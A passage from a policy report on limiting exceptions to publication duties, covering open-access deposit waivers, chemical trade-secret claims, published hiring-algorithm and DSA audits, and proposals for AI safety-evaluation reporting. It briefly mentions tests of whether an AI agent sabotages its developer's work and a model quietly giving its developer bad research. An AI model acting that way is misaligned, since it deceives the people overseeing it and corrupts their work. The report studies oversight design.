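Harvard's "over half" is a share of people and includes a professor who deposited one article out of twenty, so the share of articles could be far lower. A committee of the University of California Academic Senate described compliance in the pilot phase as low. All three universities probably had few waivers and many missing articles, but only MIT's figures show this directly.

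The waiver rate may be low partly because some authors never deposit their articles. Harvard has no penalty for failing to deposit, so an author who wants to keep an article out of DASH can do nothing, which is easier than getting a waiver. Shieber calls this a de facto waiver. Suber adds that Harvard's faculty generally get formal waivers only when a publisher requires one. The rate is therefore a better measure of publishers' demands than of authors' willingness to share.

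MIT's opt-out form, reproduced by ARL, asks authors why they are opting out. Having to give a reason may discourage waivers, as MIT's waiver rate in 2011 was lower than Harvard's. But Harvard's figure was a rough estimate, and because so many of its waivers came from one journal, the difference could easily be due to where each university's authors publish.

Most of the missing deposits seem to result from neglect. Brand describes professors with little time for the task, and a submission form that put people off in early testing because they had to choose a licence. Student employees and office staff handled most deposits. Duranceau and Kriegsman, in *Campus Open-Access Policy Implementation Models and Implications for IR Services*, describe how libraries collect articles by writing to authors, copying files from other archives and watching the campus news. MIT's library got more than 40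 extra papers in four months by asking authors for a manuscript when the news office was about to cover their research. A deposit rate of 46% therefore reflects much work by librarians as well as authors.

Articles that are not deposited may still be publicly available elsewhere. Many authors post their articles on their own websites or in subject archives, and some publish in journals that are free to read. MIT's figure counts only articles in its own repository, so it understates how much MIT research the public could read.

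Harnad (2008), in *Weaken the Harvard OA Mandate To Strengthen It*, proposed making immediate deposit compulsory and letting authors opt out only of the copyright licence. Harvard's written policy now comes close to this, because a waiver no longer excuses the author from depositing. But a deposit duty without exceptions does little if nobody enforces it.

### From request to requirement at the NIH

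The NIH, which runs the clinical trial registry, first requested deposit and later required it, so the two policies can be compared. In 2005 it began asking the researchers it funds to put their accepted manuscripts in PubMed Central, a free online archive. It had considered a requirement but settled for a request after publishers objected, according to Open Access News (2008). In November 2005 nine of the 11 members of its advisory group voted to make deposit compulsory. Congress imposed the requirement in a spending law, and it took effect in April 2008.

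| Period | Rule | Share of papers in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| May 2005 to December 2007 | Request | 19% |
| April to August 2008 | Requirement | 56% a month (estimate) |
| End of 2008 | Requirement | 49% |
| End of 2009 | Requirement | 70% |
| 2012 | Requirement | 75% |

The first two figures come from the NIH's own notice in the Federal Register (2009), and the last three from Poynder (2012), who took them from documents the agency sent him. The NIH may have calculated the two 2008 figures differently, or its early estimate may have been too high. The 19% includes all papers that reached the archive, by any route. Compliance with the request itself was below 4% in early 2006, according to NNLM's *Update on the NIH Public Access Policy* (2006).

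Whichever figures one uses, deposits rose too quickly for a gradual change in habits to be a good explanation. But when the wording of the rule changed, other things changed too. Many more journals signed agreements to take part in PubMed Central, universities became responsible for tracking whether their researchers complied, and the NIH sent reminders and introduced new online tools. These changes may have followed from the requirement, but one cannot tell from the figures how much each contributed.

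Punishment probably explains little of the rise. The NIH told Poynder that its compliance efforts had focused on outreach to institutions and publishers. Researchers who depended on the agency for their next grant may have complied without an explicit threat. Even so, a quarter of the papers were still missing four years after deposit became compulsory.

The projected cost was modest. The agency estimated that handling all 65,000 articles it then expected each year would cost $3.5 million, or about $54 per article (Open Access News, 2006).

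### What funders can do that a faculty vote cannot

In a 2018 article in *Nature*, Vincent Larivière and Cassidy Sugimoto compared 12 funders in North America and Europe. They identified more than 1.3 million papers that the funders' rules covered and found that about two-thirds were free to read. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory reports that compliance was rising over time, and notes Larivière and Sugimoto's warning that the data were full of idiosyncrasies.

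This measure is more generous than MIT's because it counts a free copy on a journal's website as well as one in a repository. The Publication Plan's *Do authors comply with funder-mandated open access policies?* (2018) reports that about half of the free papers were available both ways. Some authors would have made their papers free without any rule, so the funders can't take credit for the full two-thirds. The pooled figure also hides differences between funders and does not show which methods worked best.

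Still, funders have tools that Harvard lacks or chose not to use. They can arrange for journals to deposit articles automatically, so authors don't have to. They can also withhold payment from researchers who do not deposit, or refuse to consider any article that is not in a repository.

Belgium's French-speaking research funder made deposit in a university repository the only way to submit publications in support of a grant application, according to *Integrating Institutional and Funder Open Access Mandates* (2011). An article that a researcher leaves out does not count toward the application, so the funder does not have to chase researchers for missing deposits. Its Flemish counterpart had required deposit since 2007 but had no system for checking compliance.

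### Why developers would use a waiver differently

Most academic authors want readers, so a policy that makes sharing easier gives them something they already want. They give their articles to journals without payment. Suber reports that the average article in DASH, Harvard's open-access repository, was downloaded 731 times in a year. Only about half a dozen authors had ever asked Harvard to remove an article.

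A developer may gain by keeping a bad safety result secret. If waivers were granted automatically on request, a waiver rate below 5% would be surprising. Even a low rate would not be reassuring, because a developer could choose its waivers by result, whereas Harvard's waivers depend largely on which journal accepts an article. If five evaluations out of a hundred showed a serious danger, a 5% waiver rate would be enough to hide all of them.

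Readers also lose more from a waiver in AI than in academic publishing. A Harvard article with a waiver normally still appears in a journal, where subscribers can read it and anyone can see that it exists, while an AI evaluation with a waiver may not appear anywhere.

Harvard's separation of deposit from permission would still be useful. Developers could be required to file full results with an authority that could publish them unless the developer claimed an exception. If a developer did nothing after filing, the results would be published. The authority would also hold the waived results, so it could publish them if the reason for secrecy expired. But developers would first have to file, and most of the articles missing at MIT were lost at that step.

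## Chemical trade-secret claims with and without written justification

Harvard gives professors a waiver without asking for a reason, and few of them request one. Under one American chemical law, companies could for decades keep information secret almost as easily, and they did so in nearly every notice they filed about a new chemical. Under another, companies must justify each secrecy claim in writing, and they make hardly any. This difference suggests that requiring reasons keeps claims rare, but the two laws also differ in other ways that probably matter more.

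### Two laws on chemical secrets

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collect information about chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing a new chemical. The notice gives the chemical's identity, its intended uses, the expected production volume and any test data the company has. Before a 2016 reform, companies could mark almost any of this as confidential, often by ticking a box. EPA then had to keep it from the public and usually from state regulators.

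The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 created the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public record of how much of each listed chemical a facility releases. EPA's *Chapter 6 EPCRA Section 322* (2022) explains that a company may withhold only a chemical's specific identity and must name a generic class in its place, so readers still learn how much the facility released.

To make a claim, the company answers six questions about why the chemical's identity is a trade secret and certifies its answers, according to EPA's *EPCRA Trade Secret Forms and Instructions*. It files these answers with the report and must file them again every year, even if nothing has changed. EPA can fine a company for a frivolous claim.

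| | TSCA before 2016 | TRI | TSCA since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a company withhold? | Most information except health and safety studies | Only the chemical's identity | Most information except health and safety studies |
| Written reasons | Usually only if EPA asked | With every claim | With most claims |
| Review | About 14 challenges a year | EPA can review claims, and the public can petition it to | Most identity claims and a quarter of submissions with other claims |
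| End date | None | The company must claim again each year | Ten years for most claims, renewable |

### How many claims companies make

EPA officials estimated that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95% of new-chemical notices, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO did not count the notices itself. The estimate includes any notice with at least one claim, however minor.

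A fair comparison with TRI counts only claims about a chemical's identity. *Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) summarizes a 1992 study that EPA commissioned from Hampshire Research Associates. Denison was a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that wanted stricter limits on secrecy, but the researchers he cites had access to EPA's internal records. They found that 92% of new-chemical notices in 1990 claimed the chemical's identity as confidential. In 1988, companies made 23 trade-secret claims in more than 70,000 TRI forms, or about 0.03%.

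More recent figures for TRI alone are harder to find because EPA's estimates combine it with other reporting duties under the same law. PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks Comments on Trade Secret Paperwork Renewal*, a summary of a December 2025 notice, gives an estimate of 283 claims a year, taking 2,689 hours to prepare. EPA had raised the estimate to 7,021 hours by June 2026 because companies made more claims for 2023 and 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

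If a claim still takes about nine and a half hours, the new estimate implies roughly 740 claims a year from 55 facilities. The number that concern TRI is unverified. Even if all of them did, they would be less than 1% of the nearly 90,000 TRI reports that GAO counted in a later study. Claims are therefore still rare, though probably less so than in 1988.

### What happened when EPA asked for reasons

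TSCA does not let companies keep health and safety studies confidential, and EPA's rules treat a chemical's identity as part of such a study. Companies still claimed confidentiality in more than 20% of the studies they submitted, according to the 1992 report. In 1990 EPA challenged every claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and in each case the company dropped or narrowed the claim.

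One company reported a substantial risk from a chemical while concealing its own name and the chemical's. When EPA asked why, the company gave reasons unrelated to trade secrets, saying that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid alarming people before it had done more research.

Denison believes the trial was short-lived. By 2005 EPA was challenging about 14 claims a year, and GAO reports that companies withdrew nearly all of them. EPA chose claims that looked both improper and important, so this does not show that nearly all claims were improper. Companies were filing roughly 1,500 new-chemical notices a year, and with so few challenges they had little reason to be careful. They also faced no penalty for an improper claim, while EPA staff faced criminal penalties for wrongly disclosing confidential information.

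The secrecy had kept useful information from Illinois regulators. When companies agreed to share some of the confidential data, the regulators could use it to identify highly toxic substances that emergency crews should know about. They also found possible violations, where companies had given EPA information they should have given the state.

### Why the two rates differ

Until 1982, EPA required companies to justify confidentiality claims in writing when they filed a new-chemical notice under TSCA. From 1979 to 1982, companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70% of notices. After EPA dropped the requirement, the share rose to 92% by 1990.

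Dropping the requirement may therefore have raised the share of notices claiming secrecy by as much as 22 percentage points. But even when companies had to give reasons, they claimed secrecy in 70% of notices, about 2,000 times the TRI rate in 1988, so most of the gap between the two laws must have another cause.

Even the 22 points may overstate the effect. Companies must also notify EPA when they learn that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The share of these notices with confidentiality claims rose from 15–18% in 1983–85 to 48% in 1990, although the requirement that EPA dropped had applied to new-chemical notices, not to these. Denison attributes the rise to companies gradually learning that claims had no consequences. They could have learned the same about claims in new-chemical notices.

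The most obvious alternative explanation is that the commercial stakes differ. A new chemical may have taken years of research, and competitors may not know its structure. TRI covers a published list of chemicals, many of them widely used, so a rival rarely learns much from hearing that a factory releases a common solvent. Companies would probably make few claims about such chemicals even if they only had to tick a box.

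Written justification is also inexpensive. EPA's estimates imply a cost of about $700 per claim, which might deter a company that claims secrecy out of habit but not one with a valuable formula to protect. The recent rise in claims is consistent with this, since EPA attributes its higher estimate to more claims rather than a change in the rules.

The 1992 researchers did not credit written reasons alone. They identified four other differences in the right-to-know law:

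- a senior company official has to certify each claim
- false claims can bring civil or criminal penalties
- companies can withhold very little
- the public can see which item is missing from a form.

All five differences apply to every TRI form, so the TRI figures cannot show how much each one contributes. The comparison supports the five as a package for routine information about known products. The evidence suggests that written reasons alone have a modest effect at most.

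An AI safety evaluation is more like a new-chemical notice than a Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) form, because it describes a new product and may reveal how the developer built or tested it. A duty to justify redactions, such as the one in California's SB 53, should discourage careless redactions. But developers with real secrets, or embarrassing results they can describe as secrets, may still redact heavily.

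### Review since 2016

Since Congress reformed TSCA in June 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims in writing when they make them. Within 90 days, EPA must review all claims that keep secret the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of other claims. To meet the one-quarter requirement, EPA checks every fourth submission that contains these other claims. Some information, such as production volumes and details of manufacturing processes, is exempt from both justification and review.

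EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* gives running totals up to 1 April 2025. Subtracting the totals in earlier editions shows how decisions changed over time. The 2019 figures come from National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

| Period | Cases decided | Approved in full | Denied in full or in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 to June 2019 | 572 | 523 (91%) | 49 (9%) |
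| June 2019 to about June 2020 | 1,009 | 359 (36%) | 650 (64%) |
| About June 2020 to October 2024 | 8,648 | 5,451 (63%) | 3,197 (37%) |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | 464 | 150 (32%) | 314 (68%) |
| Total | 10,693 | 6,483 (61%) | 4,210 (39%) |

The third row is the least reliable, because in August 2021 EPA began counting most submissions about several chemicals as several cases.

Companies withdrew all their claims in another 573 cases. If these count as failures, about 42% of the claims that reached a decision or a withdrawal failed at least in part. Requiring written reasons does not seem to screen out weak claims unless somebody reads the reasons. But some denials may reflect badly prepared paperwork rather than information that did not deserve protection.

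The reason the denial rate swings so much is unverified. EPA may have become stricter, or it may have reviewed different kinds of claims at different times. Its published reasons are little help, at least for the early decisions. EDF found that EPA had explained 608 approvals with the same sentence, which said only that the submission met the legal requirements and the company had adequately supported its claims.

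The best test of the reform would be whether the share of new-chemical notices containing confidentiality claims has fallen. EPA's review statistics can't be used to check this because they count claims and omit notices without any.

### The backlog and the first expiries

EPA lists 17,364 cases as under review, but it has received 25,027 and finished with 17,507, which should leave 7,520. The change in counting may explain the mismatch. EPA finished with about 1,440 cases in the six months to April 2025, including those that turned out not to need a decision. At that pace, it would need two and a half to six years to clear the backlog, depending on which figure is right, even if companies made no new claims.

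EPA is also late in reviewing older claims. The reform requires it to check every confidential identity on its list of chemicals in active use, and it extended the deadline to February 2026 (EPA, 2025). In 2024 it completed initial reviews for 1,395 chemicals, but because of computer problems it sent companies only 254 of 520 final decisions. Whether EPA met the extended deadline is unverified.

The reform's ten-year limit first took effect in June 2026. In April, EPA (2026) published a list of claims due to expire between 22 June and 31 July, 294 in total according to Mondaq's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire*. To keep its information secret, a company must apply at least 30 days before the claim expires and justify it again. If it does nothing, EPA may publish the information without further warning. The number of companies that have applied and the amount of information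 that has become public are unverified.

Boucher reports in *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* that EPA expects the expiries to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, and that the chemical company Arkema sued in March 2026 to stop EPA disclosing confidential parts of its notices. End dates were less contentious in 2005, when industry representatives told GAO that renewing claims after five years or more would not be disruptive, because many secrets lose their value with time.

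Information exempt from substantiation can stay secret indefinitely (Bergeson & Campbell, *TSCA CBI Re-substantiation*). EPA can extend other claims for up to ten more years. If it has not decided by the expiry date, the information stays protected until it does, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The limit should therefore work well for claims that companies have forgotten or no longer need, but a slow EPA review prolongs secrecy for the claims they renew.

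## Published audits of hiring software and online platforms

Two laws already require companies to publish assessments of their algorithms, and researchers have studied what the companies published. New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates, and few employers have published anything under it. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the largest online platforms and search engines, and platforms have published thousands of pages under it.

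### How employers decide whether Local Law 144 applies

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. These duties took effect in July 2023. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply.

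The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, printed with City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool does this if the employer:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions.

Two employers can use the same software and have different duties. An employer must publish an audit if it gives the software's score 60% of the weight, but not if it weighs the score equally with an interview. Outsiders cannot see the weighting, and an employer that decides the requirement does not apply to it does not have to tell anyone.

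### Why a missing audit proves nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They looked for bias audits and the notices employers must give candidates about automated tools. They found 18 audits and 13 notices.

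The students found audits for about 5% of the employers. The share among employers in general may be lower, because the researchers deliberately included some employers they already knew had posted an audit. But the students may also have missed some documents. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing has broken the law. They list seven possible explanations for the lack of publication, only some of which involve a violation.

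| Explanation | Would it be a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is out of scope | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses a covered tool |
| It has an audit but has decided not to post it | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
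| It sends the notice by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the document somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the rules require a conspicuous place |

Of the 391 employers, 267 were advertising jobs in New York City, and 14 of those had posted audits. The compliance rate could be anywhere from 5%, if all 267 used covered tools, to 100%, if only those 14 did, and the study's data cannot narrow this range. When the researchers contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but they had an interest in reaching that conclusion.

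### Whether employers hide bad results

An employer has a reason to withhold a bad audit, because publishing it could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost much more. They also cite interviews in which auditors said clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

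Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The same auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8 for at least one group. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable audits, though the researchers note that they cannot prove it.

A larger collection of audits weakens this suspicion. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53% of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible, because a full audit has up to 23 ratios, one for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. If nine ratios in 386 are low and they are spread at random, about 42% of full audits will contain at least one. Employers evidently publish some unfavourable figures,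 but nobody knows how the unpublished audits compare.

A low ratio can also mean very little when the group is small. In the city's worked example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, seven of whom the tool selected. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This exception is statistically sensible, but it often hides how a tool treats Indigenous applicants. Employers used it to omit 20% of the ratios in the Cornell study.

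### Gaps in the published audits

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked this information for some applicants. They calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that every applicant of unknown background belonged to the group in question and the tool rejected them all. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share would be at most 28%.

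Other gaps are harder to excuse. The law requires employers to give the date they began using a tool, but the researchers couldn't find it for 86% of the audits. The rules allow auditors to use test data when there is too little real data, and some audits used randomly generated scores, which cannot show how the tool treats real people.

Several employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have ignored the annual deadline or stopped using the tool, so null compliance recurs every year.

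### The Comptroller's audit and later changes

In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

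The review covered only employers that had published something. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took the 32 companies' names from lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it benefits from stricter enforcement.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relies mainly on complaints to find violations, and job seekers can rarely know enough to complain, because they cannot see how much weight an employer gives a score. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

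Enforcement may have become stricter since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a new research division. Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. It is unverified whether the department has fined any employer under Local Law 144 or the city has changed the definition of a covered tool.

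### What the Digital Services Act requires

Platforms cannot decide for themselves that the DSA's strictest duties don't apply to them. The European Commission designates each "very large" service by name. The first 19 services, designated in April 2023, each had more than 45 million users in the EU, according to Lawfare, which publishes legal analysis. Each service then goes through an annual cycle, which *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes:

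1. The platform assesses the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as risks to elections, and takes steps to reduce them.
2. An independent auditor checks whether the platform has complied with the DSA.
3. If the auditor finds faults, the platform corrects them and documents the corrections in an audit implementation report.

The platform must send each report to regulators as soon as it is complete and publish all of them within three months of receiving the audit, according to DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*.

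Under Article 42(5) of the DSA, the platform may remove confidential information from the public version, along with anything that could weaken its security, undermine public security or harm users. It must then give regulators the full text and its reasons for the removals. Regulators also see more than the public under the EU Code of Practice, but the DSA requires the platform to publish the report itself with passages removed, not just a summary. Under California's SB 53, the developer explains its redactions to the public and need not send the full text to anyone.

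### Complete on paper, late by design

All 19 services published risk assessments and audits in late 2024, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. This 100% publication rate measures only whether the documents exist.

It is less clear whether every report was on time. The deadline for the first round was 25 November 2024. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed reports from eight platforms and dates them from August 2024 to January 2025. A January date could mean that a platform was late or had posted a revised version. For the second round, *From First to Second Iteration*, by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, gives the date as November 2025, but Scott, writing on 2 December in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025), still expected the reports "in the coming weeks".

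The legal timetable causes a longer delay. The DSA began to apply to the first 19 services in August 2023, but the public received the reports for 2023 and 2024 together in November 2024, as Reich and Calabrese (2025) note. An assessment finished in August 2023 was therefore about 15 months old when outsiders first read it. A platform could meet every deadline and still publish a description of a service that had since changed.

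### What readers learned from the reports

The amount of text the platforms removed is unverified. In *DSA risk assessment reports*, Albert (2024) lists redactions among the questions raised by the first round of reports, along with timing and format.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that the reports lacked specifics about the data, metrics and methods the platforms used to judge how serious a risk was and whether their countermeasures worked. As with the summaries under SB 53, stricter limits on redaction would not fix this, because the platforms did not write these details in the first place.

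Readers also could not easily compare platforms. Regulators had not prescribed a method for assessing risks, and *When Transparency Falls Short* found that nearly every platform used its own. Only Facebook and Instagram, which both belong to Meta, shared one. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, writes that Facebook's report sorted its risks into eight categories and 19 "problem areas". A reader can't use those categories to judge whether YouTube or TikTok handles the same risk better.

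The lack of a method also limits the auditors, who can confirm that a platform carried out an assessment but have no agreed standard for judging whether it measured enough. An auditor under Illinois's AI law could face the same problem with a vague safety framework.

Few people outside expert circles read the first reports, according to Lawfare, but Scott writes that the Commission and national authorities spent a year searching them for the most prominent and recurrent risks. The result was an overview from the European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national regulators together. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) calls the overview largely a descriptive compilation and criticizes it for not clearly matching its claims to its sources.

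Liberties and EPD found no substantive change in how platforms covered elections and civic debate in the second round of reports. Both groups campaign on these issues. They looked only at that part of the reports, so other parts may have improved. We have not verified whether the Commission has penalized any platform for submitting too thin a risk report.

### Missing audits and thin reports

The two laws fail at different points.

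| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which companies must publish? | Each employer | The Commission, by name |
| Does the law prescribe the measurements? | Yes, impact ratios by sex and race | No |
| What did researchers find? | Audits from 18 of 391 employers | Reports from all 19 services |
| What can't readers tell? | Whether a missing audit was due | How well the platform measured its risks |

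Because Local Law 144 requires audits to publish numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate the published ratios, test the effect of missing data and show that some audits were less reassuring than they looked. The DSA reports contain much more text but less that readers can recalculate. But readers know which companies must produce a report, so they can at least criticize a company by name for a poor one.

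SB 53 shares a weakness with each law, because outsiders may not know which models are in scope and the summaries need not contain numbers. The dispute over Gemini 3 Deep Think was a case of null compliance, since nobody outside Google could establish whether a report was due. AI developers are few and closely watched, so outsiders will usually notice when a major release has no report, but they had no such chance with most of New York's employers.

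## Proposals for a publication duty whose exceptions stay narrow

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they discover in testing, as CNA explained in September 2026. The most detailed attempt to create such a duty is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. It copies much of California's SB 53 and adds a federal regulator, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Researchers and policy groups have proposed rules that would go further in some respects.

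### A fixed list of contents

A law could list the facts each report must contain, whereas SB 53 accepts summaries. For chemical and biological tests, the STREAM checklist by McCaslin and colleagues is the obvious starting point.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews federal proposals that OpenAI published in June. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a workable transparency duty needs defined fields, a reporting schedule, a place to file and someone to settle disputes over redactions. Khan also argues that developers should file a confidential, unredacted version so that a regulator can check whether the public one is complete.

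The FRONTIER Act is vague about what developers must publish. It would require "information relating to" each assessment of catastrophic risk and its results, which sounds stricter than California's rule. But a later clause calls this material "summaries", so a developer could argue that one sentence per test is enough. The Under Secretary could make a detailed checklist binding by regulation, but doesn't have to.

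A checklist written into a statute would become outdated. STREAM covers chemistry and biology, and a test of whether an AI agent sabotages its developer's work would need different items. A regulator could keep the list current by updating it every year, but developers might still publish only what it requires.

The list could also include the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation results that Bowen and colleagues want developers to disclose. Pre-mitigation scores are harder to publish safely because attackers can use them to see which model's safeguards are worth breaking. For an open-weight model, the score also shows what anyone could get by removing the safeguards. But a score does not explain how to make a weapon, and defenders also need to know what models can do. If a particular score would help attackers, the developer could give it to the regulator and tell the public only whether the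 model passed the threshold.

A developer that builds safety training into every stage may have no model without safeguards to test, so it would have to train one just for that purpose.

### Reports on internal models

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deal with models that developers use for their own research and engineering. Their definition includes any model that does work such as writing training code or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it as well. They propose 15 or so disclosures about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and would start with four that cost companies little:

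- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors for, and how it plans to respond
- how far its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- what safeguards it applies to internal models
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The public would get a high-level report, and regulators or independent evaluators would get a fuller one. Some details would have to stay confidential. For example, a developer that revealed a large shift of computing power to internal research could prompt its rivals to speed up their own research.

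Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check them. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, because regulators could later hold a false report against the company. That deterrent works only if the truth comes out. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it in July, but a developer might not notice if its model quietly gave it bad research.

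Giving outside evaluators access to models is a better answer. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since let METR examine their most capable internal models, in the first assessment of these risks across several companies.

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of internal risks, normally every three months. The public would not receive any of these summaries, but the Under Secretary would have to review them, unlike the California office that receives similar ones.

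### Release day or every quarter

A report due on release day is easy to police, because anyone can see when it is missing. But a report that can hold up a release will get finished on time, even if its quality suffers. Companies are often in a rush to release models, and the report may fall to safety researchers who have more useful work to do. A duty tied to release also misses models that stay inside the company, and may give the impression that risk begins only once customers can use a model.

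One alternative is to require a report every quarter or within a month of each release. The law could allow a further delay of a few months for unannounced models, so that developers need not reveal their plans to competitors.

Quarterly reports alone would be a step backwards for released models. If releases fell at random within each quarter, customers would use a new model for an average of about 45 days, and up to 90, before its results appeared. Critics objected when xAI took 42 days to report on Grok 4.

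Charnock and colleagues would require a report on internal models every 90 days or whenever their use changes significantly, whichever comes first. The developer would have to judge which changes are significant, and frequent changes could lead it to rush its reports, so this schedule has the same problem as release-day reports. When little has changed, a short update that mostly confirms the previous report would reduce the work.

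The best compromise is probably to publish the report in two parts. A developer already has its scores when it decides to release a model, so it could publish them that day, along with the thresholds and the exact version tested. The full account of its methods could follow within a month. The EU Code does the reverse, letting developers send their conclusions first and the evidence later. Reports on internal models could follow a quarterly schedule.

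### Controls on exceptions

The experience with clinical trials, chemicals and other older publication duties suggests six ways to keep exceptions narrow.

| Control | What it would involve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | The developer lists a test before running it | Informal trial runs can stay off the list |
| Substantiation | The developer gives written reasons for each thing it withholds | Reasons are cheap to write |
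| Outside review | A regulator or auditor can reject an exception | Few people are qualified to judge |
| Expiry | The developer publishes when the exception ends, or justifies it again | Slow reviews prolong secrecy |
| Public log | The regulator lists every exception, with its ground and end date | An entry may hint at the secret |
| Full deposit | The developer files complete results, whatever it publishes | The archive becomes a target for thieves |

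Registration would let outsiders count missing results, as it does for clinical trials. A register could stay manageable by covering only the tests a developer promises in its framework and any others it relies on when deciding to release a model. Each entry would name the test, the model version, the planned number of attempts and the score that would cause concern. The regulator could keep entries confidential until release day and then publish them with their original dates. A developer could still try a test informally, see a bad result and never register it, so outside examiners would need to look for such runs. The FRONTIER Act would create a public list of large developers but not of tests.

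The bill includes substantiation and a partial form of deposit. A developer that redacts a report would have to explain the redaction in public and keep the hidden text for at least five years. It would also have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which California's law does not require.

However, the Under Secretary would receive only an unredacted copy of the published document. If a developer leaves a result out of its report altogether, the unredacted copy will not contain it either. The duty to deposit results therefore needs its own list of required contents, as the EU's Model Report has.

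The federal bill's other terms are loose. California allows only redactions "necessary" to protect a listed interest, but the federal bill omits that word, and its redactions never expire. A developer that supplies a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons may postpone the whole public report until it deploys the model without such an agreement, which may never happen. The Under Secretary would still receive the report straight away.

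The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, as in California, but here each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that published a report as late as Grok 4's could face up to $42 million in penalties.

Outside review would be harder to provide. The bill requires an annual audit, and the auditor could see unredacted reports, but would check only whether the developer followed its own framework. Illinois's audit also covers redactions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of audit assurance and describes the top two as infeasible for now. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. An auditor can therefore judge the passages a developer hands over, but can't be sure of having seen every test.

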